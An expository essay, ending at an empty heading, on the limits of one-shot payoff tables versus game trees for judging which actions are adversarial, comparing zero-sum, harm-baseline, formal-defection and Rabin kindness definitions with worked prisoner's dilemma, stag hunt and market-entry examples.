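# Limits of one-shot game models for judging which actions are adversarial

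## The one-shot game and the game tree

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest model is the one-shot game, in which each participant chooses one action without seeing the others' choices. Economists and computer scientists use one-shot games to work out what a self-interested agent would do. They can also be used to judge which actions are adversarial, meaning roughly that they work against somebody else, though the word has no standard definition and the possible definitions differ in important ways. A one-shot model leaves out the order of moves, what happened before, what will happen afterwards, and any link between the participants' choices. An action that looks hostile in such a model may look different once these are included, and one that looks harmless may turn out to be hostile.

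### The prisoner's dilemma as a table

Each player in a game has a set of actions, where an action is a single move at one point of the interaction. Each combination of actions leads to an outcome, and a player's payoff is a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. The payoff covers everything the player cares about. *Representations of Games*, a textbook section on these models, includes fairness, altruism and the well-being of society, so a player who maximises payoff is not necessarily selfish in the everyday sense.

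The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the police have arrested two people for an armed robbery but lack the evidence to convict them of it. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess they get five years each, and if neither does they get two years each for stealing the getaway car. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other prisoner) and confessing counts as defecting. With the prison terms turned into payoffs, Player 1's first in each pair, the game looks like this:

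| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation, T = 5. Two cooperators each get the reward, R = 3, and two defectors each get the punishment, P = 1. A player who cooperates against a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0.

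Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, count any game of this shape as a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, and note that some definitions also require R to exceed the average of T and S. The payoffs above meet both conditions; R is 3, and the average of T and S is 2.5. The second condition makes the total payoff largest under mutual cooperation, at 6, compared with 5 when one player defects and 2 when both do. But adding payoffs across players requires deciding how much each player counts. Multiplying all of Player 1's payoffs by 1,000 would not change Player 1's preferences, yet the total would then be largest when Player 1 defects alone.

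A table like this is a game in normal form, which gives every player's payoff for each combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do at every point where they might have to move. Here each player moves once without knowing the other's move, so a strategy is just a single action.

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Player 2, and both players defect and get 1. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation there drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because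 either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, a fact that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats as the most important one about the dilemma.

This reasoning does not require ill will, since self-interested agents, in the sense used in *Multiagent Systems*, need not want to harm each other. The payoffs represent what each player wants and do not separately represent motives towards the other player.

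### The same dilemma as a tree

The table doesn't show the order of moves, so to include it, game theorists draw the game in extensive form, as a tree. Each branching point, or node, belongs either to one player, who must move there, or to chance, as with the deal at the start of a poker hand. Each branch is an action, and each end point carries a payoff for every player. Only one path leads from the root of the tree to any given node, so a node corresponds to exactly one history, the sequence of actions so far. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, calls the nodes histories.

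Suppose Player 2 sees Player 1's move before choosing. The tree starts at a node where Player 1 cooperates or defects. Each branch leads to a node where Player 2 has the same two actions, so the tree has four leaves. Player 2 chooses between the leaves (3, 3) and (0, 5) if Player 1 cooperated, and between (5, 0) and (1, 1) if Player 1 defected.

Now suppose that Player 2 has to choose without seeing Player 1's move. The tree keeps the same nodes, branches and payoffs, but a loop is added around Player 2's two nodes. The loop marks them as a single information set, a group of nodes that the player choosing there cannot tell apart, so Player 2 must take the same action at both. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that the tree could equally well be drawn with Player 2 at the root.

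In this sense, players can move simultaneously even if they act at different times. The Stanford entry gives the example of two competing firms, one of which decides on its marketing campaign months before the other. The firms move simultaneously as long as neither knows the other's decision when it makes its own.

The loop also changes how many strategies Player 2 has, because a strategy picks one action for each information set. With one information set there are two strategies, cooperate and defect. With two information sets there are 2 × 2 = 4:

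- cooperate whatever Player 1 did;
- defect whatever Player 1 did;
- copy Player 1's move;
- do the opposite of Player 1's move.

Player 1 has two strategies in both versions.

The extra strategies do not change the outcome of this game, which can be checked by backward induction, or working backwards from the leaves of the tree. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 1 defects, Player 2 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 2 therefore defects at both nodes. Player 1 then gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Player 1 defects as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reaches the same result with its own payoffs, and adds that the order of moves often does change the outcome in other games.

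### Three assumptions

A modeller who writes down the two-by-two table and stops there has made three assumptions: simultaneous choice, a single round and independent choice.

When players choose simultaneously, neither can respond to the other's move within the game. Player 2 cannot copy Player 1's decision to cooperate or defect, because Player 2 must choose before seeing it. For the same reason, Player 1 cannot influence Player 2 by moving first and letting Player 2 see the move.

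A single round means that the players have no past together and no future. This excludes retaliation, reputation and any trust that takes time to build. To drop the assumption, let the players play the same table again and again, each able to see all earlier rounds. A strategy can now depend on the history, and someone has to decide how to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The usual device is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, often written δ, that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A stream of payoffs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on is then worth

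x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …

Two players who cooperate forever each get 3/(1 − δ), which is 6 if δ is 0.5 and 30 if δ is 0.9. One can also read δ as the probability that another round will follow. At δ = 0 only the first round counts, so the repeated game reduces to the one-shot game. Modelling a lasting relationship as a one-shot game therefore gives its future no weight.

The assumption that players choose independently is harder to spot. Players may randomise over their actions (a mixed strategy), and in the normal form the probability of each outcome is then the product of the players' separate probabilities. If both players in the dilemma decide by tossing their own fair coins, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, and each player expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. If instead both watch the same coin, cooperating on heads and defecting on tails, each still cooperates half the time, but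 they never end up with only one player defecting, and each expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2. No pair of separate coins, however weighted, can produce that pattern. Self-interested players would not obey the coin in this game, since defecting still gives a higher payoff, so the example only shows what independence rules out. The players watching the same coin still choose at the same moment without seeing each other's move, so choices can be simultaneous without being independent.

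Vidal explains in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that an agent facing several others could in principle learn a joint model of their behaviour, which would capture any correlation between them. But the number of joint combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so most learning systems keep one model per agent and treat the agents as independent.

### A table of actions and a table of strategies

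So far "normal form" and "one-shot game" have appeared together, and many teachers use them as synonyms. In lecture slides on multi-agent reinforcement learning, Martin (2026) equates normal-form games with one-shot games and places repeated games, which involve history, one level up. Other introductions use the normal form more broadly. According to *Representations of Games*, an "action" in the definition is typically a whole strategy, and may even be a controller, the program that runs the agent throughout. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains how to convert any game with several stages into a single-stage game in which everyone chooses at once, by letting each "action" in the table stand for an entire strategy in the longer game.

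The sequential dilemma, where Player 2 sees Player 1's move, comes out like this:

| | Always cooperate | Copy | Do the opposite | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table has a column for each way Player 2 can respond to Player 1's move. In the two-by-two table, defecting was better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 did. Here, if Player 2 copies Player 1's move, Player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises still has Player 1 defecting and Player 2 always defecting, but defecting is no longer a dominant strategy for Player 1.

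A payoff table of single actions leaves out the rest of the interaction, while one of complete strategies summarises a whole game tree, though game theorists disagree about whether the summary loses anything. The two kinds look alike, so it helps to check which one a given table is.

The size of a payoff table usually shows whether it lists single actions or complete plans. If the players go through the dilemma twice and see the first round's result before the second, each has five decision points, one in the first round and one after each of its four possible results. A complete plan has to cover all five, including those that the player's own first move will rule out. Each player therefore has 2⁵ = 32 strategies, and the table has 1,024 cells, although the tree has only 16 leaves. With three rounds, each player has 21 decision points and 2,097,152 strategies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent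 Environments* (2017) states that converting a tree generally produces a matrix exponential in the size of the original game. Shoham and Leyton-Brown add that the tiny tables in textbooks wrongly suggest that the normal form is more compact than the tree. A payoff table of modest size for a long interaction is therefore almost certainly a table of single actions.

### Why modellers use the one-shot form

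Modellers have good reasons to prefer the small table. A two-player game with two actions each needs eight numbers, or four if it is symmetric like the dilemma, which took only two comparisons to solve. Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark that most people in the field see the normal form as the fundamental representation of a game. It is still the usual starting point. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language models interact, defines the normal-form game at the start of its theory section. *STEER* (2024), a test of economic rationality in language models, states that the matrix can represent any strategic interaction but is most often used for simultaneous decisions.

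Vidal makes the most direct case for the one-shot model, arguing that it is the simplest type of game and suits many encounters among software agents and robots, especially those that mostly require coordination. For example, bidders in a sealed-bid auction submit their bids and the outcome follows, and two robots on a collision course must each decide whether to swerve. Vidal also argues that many scenarios that seem to need a game tree can be described as a series of one-shot games, and reports that many multi-agent systems researchers do this.

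The one-shot model fits the auction and the robots well. The argument about longer scenarios is weaker, because it depends on what the agents remember. If they treat each encounter as new, a series of one-shot games describes them accurately. But if they respond to earlier encounters, a modeller who analyses each encounter separately misses those responses, which may be most of what needs judging in a conflict.

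In the two-by-two table, Player 2's defection is a single action that a list of hostile actions must either include or leave out. In the tree where Player 2 sees the first move, there are two defections. One follows cooperation and takes Player 1 from 3 to 0. The other follows defection and takes Player 1 from 5 to 1. The second reduces Player 1's payoff by more, yet many people would call the first an attack and the second self-defence. This raises the question of whether the list of hostile actions changes with the model.

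## How a one-shot model labels an action adversarial

In the two-by-two table, a defection can be judged only by its payoffs, so calling it adversarial requires a rule for classifying actions by their payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects) are enough to show how four such rules work and where they fail.

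### Opposed interests

The simplest rule applies to whole games. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so any move that helps one player hurts the other. The same is true of constant-sum games, where the payoffs add up to some other fixed number, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI system that advises a defender and an attacker, who then play a one-shot zero-sum game against each other. They assume the game is zero-sum because this lets them define helpfulness and harmfulness precisely enough to prove theorems, which they say is harder in other games. They do not think that most real interactions are zero-sum.

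One of their examples is a treasure hunt. The treasure is equally likely to be at either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each pick one place to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player's expected payoff is 1/2. Suppose the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is. The attacker still guesses right half the time. The defender gets 1/2 when he does and 1 when he doesn't, so she averages 3/4 and he averages 1/4. Compared with no advice, she gains 1/4 and he loses 1/4. If the AI tells both players, each gets 1/2.

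The paper's main theorem is about advice that both players can read. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best plan is a maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff, and the attacker has a matching best plan. Either can be hard to find from scratch in a large game. But in almost all zero-sum games, anyone who knows the defender's best plan can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be much easier. So if public advice always gives the defender her best plan, an attacker who can solve such equations can find his too.

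Assuming zero-sum payoffs also presupposes the hostility that the label is supposed to establish. Mattsson and colleagues explain that such payoffs in effect make hurting the defender the attacker's only goal. The same is true of the defender, whose only goal is to hurt the attacker. In the treasure hunt, the two players have identical options and payoffs, so swapping the names "attacker" and "defender" would change nothing in the game, and only the story told about it identifies one player as the aggressor.

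The prisoner's dilemma is not constant-sum, since both players gain 2 if they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Their interests conflict in some comparisons of outcomes and coincide in others, so the rule cannot classify the game as a whole. Under a looser rule, a single action is adversarial if it raises the actor's payoff and lowers the other player's. Defecting then qualifies whether the other player cooperates (Player 1 gains 2 and Player 2 loses 3) or defects (Player 1 gains 1 and Player 2 loses 4).

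### Harm against a baseline

A second rule depends only on the other player's loss, not on the actor's gain. Under this rule, an action is adversarial if it leaves the other player worse off than some baseline outcome. Several baselines are reasonable in the dilemma. The table below shows how much Player 2 loses when Player 1 defects.

| Baseline | Loss to a cooperating Player 2, who gets 0 | Loss to a defecting Player 2, who gets 1 |
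|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 acts as before | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

Under the first baseline, which isolates the effect of Player 1's own choice, defecting against a defector is more harmful than defecting against a cooperator. If the baseline is mutual cooperation, defecting against a cooperator is more harmful. If the baseline is mutual defection, which self-interest predicts, defecting against a defector does no harm.

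A fourth candidate is the payoff Player 2 would have had if the two players had never met. The table doesn't include that outcome, so the modeller must supply a number. If that number is 0.5, even mutual defection, which gives Player 2 a payoff of 1, leaves Player 2 better off than if the players had never met.

For games that are not zero-sum, Mattsson and colleagues use a baseline of this sort, the same game without the AI. In one example, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and a defender can guess which or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between L and R. The defender loses 10 if she guesses wrong, so without the AI she declines. The attacker's best response is then R, which gives the defender 3.

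If an AI that knows the state can tell her in private, she will guess correctly. The attacker foresees this and switches to L, so she ends up with 2, which is 1 less than in the game without the AI. But once the attacker has settled on L, a defender who hears nothing would decline and get only 1, so the message raises her payoff from 1 to 2. Whether the AI helped or harmed her depends on whether the baseline removes the AI or only its message.

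In another example, the AI can speak only in public, and the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and either type of defender gets a payoff of 2. With it, the AI announces when a defender is strong, so the attacker does not attack and she gets 3. When the AI is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, and she gets −10. The average payoff for defenders falls from 2 to −3.5, although the strong half do better. So defining a baseline also requires specifying whether to compare outcomes case by case or on average.

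People often base their baselines on the past. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) cites evidence that a firm's past prices strongly affect whether consumers think its current price is fair. A one-shot model has no past prices, so a modeller who wants to use that baseline has to specify it separately.

### Formal defection

Alex Turner's definition of defection combines the actor's gain with a loss to the group. It starts from a strategy profile s, which is a list of one strategy for each player, and from a set of non-negative weights w that determine how much each player's payoff counts. Write u for payoffs and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. Switching to action a is then a defection by player i if it meets two conditions:

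1. Personal gain: uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(s)
2. Social loss: Σ wⱼuⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σ wⱼuⱼ(s)

The other players' strategies stay fixed in both comparisons, so the profile s is the baseline. An action counts as adversarial only relative to a stated profile and weights.

Four results follow almost at once:

- In a constant-sum game with equal weights nobody can defect, because the total never falls.
- In a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff, nobody can defect either, since whatever the actor gains everyone gains.
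- Nobody can defect from a Nash equilibrium, because the first condition cannot hold there.
- A change that leaves no player worse off (a Pareto improvement) is never a defection, because it cannot lower the weighted total.

In the prisoner's dilemma with equal weights, Player 1's switch from cooperating to defecting meets both conditions whatever Player 2 does. If Player 2 cooperates, the switch raises Player 1's payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the total from 6 to 5. If Player 2 defects, it raises Player 1's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the total from 5 to 2.

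Self-defence gets the same label as exploiting a partner who cooperates, which makes it hard to read formal defection as hostility. Measuring the size of the social loss makes the problem worse, because self-defence lowers the total payoff by 3 and exploitation lowers it by only 1.

The modeller can avoid labelling Player 1's defection adversarial by choosing a different profile as s. If s is mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium, Player 1 does not deviate from s by defecting. But neither does Player 2, so Player 2's defection isn't labelled adversarial either. To label only Player 2 as the aggressor, the modeller would already have to know which player stopped cooperating first.

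The definition also covers some actions that come from caution. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each gets 4 if both go for the stag and 2 if both go for hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 1. Suppose Player 1 goes for the stag with probability 0.4. Player 2 then expects 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from the stag and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 from a hare. Switching from stag to hare gains Player 2 only 0.2, while the two players' expected total payoff falls from 5.6 to 4. The switch is therefore a formal defection, even though Player 2's only reason for it is a well-founded doubt that Player 1 will go for the stag.

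### Whose payoff counts, and for how much

The formal definition of defection adds the players' payoffs together, so whether an action counts as defection can depend on how the payoffs are weighted. If Player 1's payoff counts twice as much as Player 2's, mutual cooperation is worth 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. Player 1 raises the weighted total to 2 × 5 + 0 = 10 by exploiting a cooperator, so this causes no social loss and is not defection. But if Player 1 defects in self-defence against a defector, the weighted total falls from 5 to 3, and the definition counts this as defection.

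Equal weights give the same result if the temptation payoff is large enough. If it rises from 5 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, exploiting a cooperator raises the total from 6 to 8, while defecting against a defector lowers it from 8 to 2. The game still has the payoff ordering of a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't meet definitions that also require R to exceed the average of T and S.

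The players' preferences do not determine the weights, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) restate this standard result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, which studies games where machines act on behalf of people. To measure how much two players' preferences differ, they first convert each player's utility function to a standard form, and they note that many such forms are possible.

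One simple way to standardise payoffs is to set each player's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, this cancels any doubling of Player 1's payoffs, so both defections count as adversarial again. But standardising is also a way of choosing weights, because it gives the same range to a player who could lose a house and a player who could lose an afternoon.

Critics of formal defection illustrate this point with two people on a desert island who trade potatoes for milk, with no market to set a price. They ask at what rate of exchange a hard bargainer becomes a thief. If the weights are open, either trader can claim to need the goods more, and the definition rules out nothing. Turner replies that the definition is meant to be descriptive. It determines which actions are defections once someone has supplied the weights, but does not determine what is fair or where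 the weights should come from.

The reply keeps the definition mathematically sound, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular act was hostile, because the parties to a conflict usually disagree about how much each side's losses matter. A modeller can at least report how far the verdict depends on the weights, since a verdict that holds for every plausible weight is more informative than one that holds only for equal weights. With Player 2's weight set at 1, exploiting a cooperator is a formal defection as long as Player 1's weight is below 1.5, and defecting against a defector is one as long as that weight is below 4.

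The critics proposed dropping the weights and considering whether a player is trying to stay on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This test distinguishes a trader who drives a hard bargain from one who deliberately makes everyone worse off, because only the first stays on the frontier. Turner objects that exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma also lies on the frontier. At (5, 0), Player 2 can gain only if Player 1 loses, and mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes below the frontier. The test therefore doesn't identify defecting against a cooperator as adversarial.

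Another suggestion was to define defection as profiting from a breach of the strategy that the group expected its members to follow. This definition does not require adding payoffs across players, but it does require knowing what the players expected or agreed, which a payoff table does not record. It also counts breaking an agreement as defection even when the breach benefits everyone.

### Kindness

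Rabin starts from the psychological observation that people often give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are not, so he needs a measure of how well one player is treating another. Given what player i believes player j is doing, each of i's actions leads to a known pair of payoffs, so i is in effect choosing from a list of payoff pairs. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, compare this choice to the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say.

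Player i's kindness to j is

fᵢ = (uⱼ − uⱼᵉ) / (uⱼʰ − uⱼᵐⁱⁿ), where uⱼᵉ = (uⱼʰ + uⱼˡ) / 2.

Here uⱼ is the payoff that i's action gives to j, uⱼʰ is the most that i could have given, and uⱼᵐⁱⁿ is the least. uⱼˡ is also the least that i could have given, but it excludes any option that another option improves on for one player without making the other worse off. The equitable payoff uⱼᵉ is halfway between uⱼʰ and uⱼˡ. The score is positive if i gives j more than the equitable payoff and negative if i gives less. It is 0 if i's choice doesn't affect j's payoff.

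If Player 1 believes that Player 2 will cooperate, Player 1 can choose between the outcomes (3, 3) and (5, 0), so Player 2 gets 3 or 0 and the equitable payoff is 1.5. Defecting scores (0 − 1.5)/(3 − 0) = −1/2. If Player 1 believes that Player 2 will defect, the possible outcomes are (0, 5) and (1, 1), and the equitable payoff is 3. Defecting scores (1 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −1/2. Cooperating scores +1/2 in both cases.

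Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, work through the same payoffs and get the same scores. (Their formula for the equitable payoff has a minus sign where Rabin has a plus, but their numbers follow his average.)

The two scores match because both actors choose between an option that is better for themselves and one that is better for the other player. In any such choice, the equitable payoff is the midpoint of the other player's two possible payoffs, and the denominator is the full difference between them. The less generous option therefore scores −1/2, whether it lowers the other player's payoff by 3, 4 or 4,000. As with formal defection, exploitation and self-defence get the same label.

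In return, the function's scores don't depend on the weights. Multiplying either player's payoffs by a positive number changes no score, so nobody has to decide how much Player 1's payoff is worth in units of Player 2's. But the scores also don't depend on the actor's stakes. Isoni and Sugden point out that the measure doesn't account for how much a player gives up to help or harm. Someone who harms a partner for a trivial gain scores the same as someone who does it to avoid ruin.

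Kindness depends on what else the player could have done. Rabin considers a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which Player 2 can only cooperate. Player 2's kindness is then 0, and Player 1 has no reason to be grateful. Likewise, a Player 2 who can only defect is not being unkind. A one-shot model can therefore distinguish a forced act from a free one, provided the modeller leaves out options the player didn't really have.

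The score also depends on what counts as equitable. In Rabin's model of a monopoly, the seller sets a price while the buyer sets the most he will pay. When the two match, any price above the seller's cost counts as unkind. If the product costs 2 to make and is worth 10 to the buyer, a price of 6 scores −1/4 and a price of 10 scores −1/2. A price of 6 splits the gains from the sale equally, but it still counts as unkind because the buyer would have paid no more than 6, so the seller took all he could.

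Changing the benchmark can change how a model labels an action. Isoni and Sugden consider a case in which one player entrusts something to another, fully expecting a return that leaves both better off. Under Rabin's measure, this trust is neither kind nor unkind, because the only alternative was worse for both players. A later model by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, which extends kindness to game trees, uses a different equitable payoff as its benchmark and classifies the same act as kind.

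Two other small games from Rabin's paper show that whether an action is formally a defection doesn't determine whether it is kind. In the first, two shoppers find the last two cans of soup, and each can either share or try to grab both. They get one can each if they do the same thing, and a lone grabber gets both. In the second, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the boxing. If both go to the opera, the opera fan gets 2 and the boxing fan gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0. A boxing fan who knows that the other is going to the opera and goes to the boxing anyway therefore lowers both payoffs to 0.

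| Action | Change for the actor | Change for the other player | Formal defection, equal weights | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting against a cooperator | +2 | −3 | Yes | −1/2 |
| Defecting against a defector | +1 | −4 | Yes | −1/2 |
| Grabbing both cans from a sharer | +1 | −1 | No | −1/2 |
| Going to the boxing alone | −1 | −2 | No | −1 |

Grabbing the soup is not defection, because one shopper's gain exactly offsets the other's loss. The same is true of any theft in which the goods are worth as much to the thief as to the owner. Going to the boxing alone is not defection either, because the boxing fan loses by it. But an act that hurts the other person and also leaves the actor worse off is about as clearly hostile as an action in a payoff table can be, and it gets the lowest possible score on the kindness function. Using formal defection as a test for adversarial behaviour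 therefore misses spiteful acts as well as this kind of theft.

### Who started it

Rabin's full model does have a place for retaliation, though not in the kindness score. A player's overall utility in it is

Uᵢ = uᵢ + fⱼ(1 + fᵢ),

where fⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. If fⱼ is negative, i's utility is higher when fᵢ is low, so i wants to be unkind in return. Baumann and Baumann multiply all the payoffs in the dilemma by a factor x to see how the size of the stakes matters. When both players expect defection, Player 1 gets x − 0.25 by defecting and −0.75 by cooperating. Defecting is better by x + 0.5, of which x is material gain and 0.5 comes from striking back. Mutual defection is stable at any stakes. Mutual cooperation is stable only if x is at most 0.25, because a player who expects cooperation gets 3x + 0.75 by cooperating and 5x + 0.25 by defecting.

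In mutual defection, each player is unkind partly because the other is, and neither was unkind first. A one-shot model has no record of past actions, so each player responds to what they believe the other is doing.

The other three rules have the same problem. Suppose two players end up at (1, 1). Player 1 may have defected first, with Player 2 defecting in response, or the reverse, or both may have defected without knowing what the other would do. All three histories end in the same cell of the two-by-two table. Because the table is symmetric, any rule that uses only its payoffs and treats the players alike must give them both the same label, however it defines harm.

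The payoffs also cover only the current round. When Player 1 defects against a defector, the total falls from 5 to 2, and the one-shot model labels the action adversarial because of that loss. If the defection persuades Player 2 to join Player 1 in cooperating from then on, the total rises to 6 in every later round, compared with 5 if Player 1 had kept cooperating with a defector. Without discounting, three such rounds make up for the loss. If Player 2 instead retaliates more harshly, the damage is greater than the table shows.

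An action can also look better in one round than it does over several. Mattsson and colleagues use a one-shot model and describe sequential interaction as a particularly valuable extension of it. They point out that an attacker might cooperate for several rounds to get valuable advice later. A one-shot model applied to each round separately would label none of the attacker's actions adversarial until the last round.

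## Whether a payoff matrix can stand in for a game tree

A payoff matrix of one round's actions can't represent an attacker's plan to cooperate for several rounds to get valuable advice later, but a matrix of complete strategies can. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, held that a matrix of strategies is enough to analyse any game, however many moves it has. If they were right, a modeller judging hostile behaviour doesn't need the game tree, provided the matrix is big enough.

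### The case for the matrix

Suppose two chess players each write a book of instructions with a move for every position they could face, and a referee plays out the game from the two books. Neither player has seen the other's book, so the players have in effect each made one choice at the same time, and a payoff matrix can list the result for every pair of books. Writing the instructions in advance takes no option away from either player, because the instructions can depend on what the opponent does.

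Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, defend a careful version of the argument. They accept that some games have a sequential structure and that people can reason validly from it. But they argue that a player who had to decide everything in advance could think through every issue that would come up during play, and that each issue would affect the player's incentives exactly as it would during play.

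The tree also has a weakness of its own, which is that modellers can draw the same situation in several ways. Thompson (1952), in *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, described four ways to redraw a tree:

- **Interchanging simultaneous moves.** If neither player sees the other's move, the tree can put either player first.
- **Coalescing moves.** A player who makes two decisions in a row and learns nothing in between can make them as one. Deciding whether to go out and then where to go becomes a single choice between home, the cinema and the pub.
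- **Adding a superfluous move.** The modeller gives a player an extra choice that affects nobody's payoff.
- **Inflation and deflation.** The modeller splits or merges information sets that differ only in what the same player did earlier.

Thompson proved that these changes can turn one finite game into another exactly when the two have the same reduced normal form, which is the payoff table after the modeller merges any strategies that give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. His result covered games without chance moves. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, added two more changes to deal with chance, and de Bruin (1999), in *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence*, proved that all six preserve the reduced normal form.

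*Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, illustrates merging with a small game. Player 1 can stop the game or continue. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 can stop or continue, and if Player 2 also continues, Player 1 chooses once more. Player 1 has two decision points and therefore four strategies. Two of these strategies stop the game immediately and differ only in a later choice that Player 1 will never face. Merging those two leaves Player 1 with three strategies.

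Kohlberg and Mertens asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing, meaning that rational players who expect the equilibrium will stick to it. One of their conditions, invariance, requires the answer to depend only on the reduced normal form, on the grounds that two descriptions of the same problem should have the same rational solution. Govindan and Wilson (2004), in *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, call this the orthodox view.

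The argument depends on the claim that the transformations are harmless. Perea writes in *Transformations of Games* that invariance is desirable if one believes that a transformation does not affect the strategic features of the game. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that inflation and deflation do affect them, because merging information sets in this way can leave players unable to remember their own past moves. They also show that Thompson's result holds without this transformation if one of the other three is modified, so their objection does little to weaken the orthodox view.

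### An empty threat

The usual counterexample is a game about market entry. One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each firm −1. With the entrant's payoff first, the matrix is:

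| | Accommodate if the entrant enters | Fight if the entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

It is an equilibrium for the entrant to enter and the incumbent to accommodate. The entrant's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would drop from 1 to −1 if it fought. It is also an equilibrium for the entrant to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight. The entrant's payoff would drop from 0 to −1 if it entered, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because it never has to carry out the plan. If the incumbent would fight with probability p, the entrant expects (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from entering, so a probability of one half is enough to keep it out.

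In the tree, the incumbent moves only after the entrant has entered. At that point fighting gives it −1 and accommodating gives it 1, so it accommodates. An entrant who foresees this enters. The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out therefore depends on a threat the incumbent would not carry out.

Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game with the same structure and credit the economist Reinhard Selten with explaining, in 1965, that two unreasonable expectations can each make the other look reasonable. If the entrant fears a fight, it is sensible to stay out, and if the incumbent is confident that nobody will enter, it loses nothing by planning to fight.

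Selten's remedy was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the tree that one can treat as a game in its own right. It starts at a single node and doesn't cut through any information set. The strategies in a subgame-perfect equilibrium must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to accommodate. The equilibrium with the threat fails the test, and the one with entry passes. Selten proved that every finite game tree has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium. (The incumbent might still deter entry if it could first make an investment that made fighting worthwhile, but that would be a different game.)

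The threat also doesn't count as formal defection, which requires the actor to gain while everyone else's strategy stays the same. Planning to fight never gives the incumbent more than planning to accommodate, so it isn't a defection under any baseline or set of weights. Measuring harm with the entrant's strategy held fixed also misses the threat, because an entrant that stays out gets 0 under both plans. The threat hurts the entrant only by keeping it out, and the loss appears when one compares the equilibrium in which it stays out and gets 0 with the one in which it enters and gets 1. How much weight that loss deserves depends on whether a sensible entrant would believe the threat, which is where the matrix and tree analyses differ.

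### What the matrix leaves out

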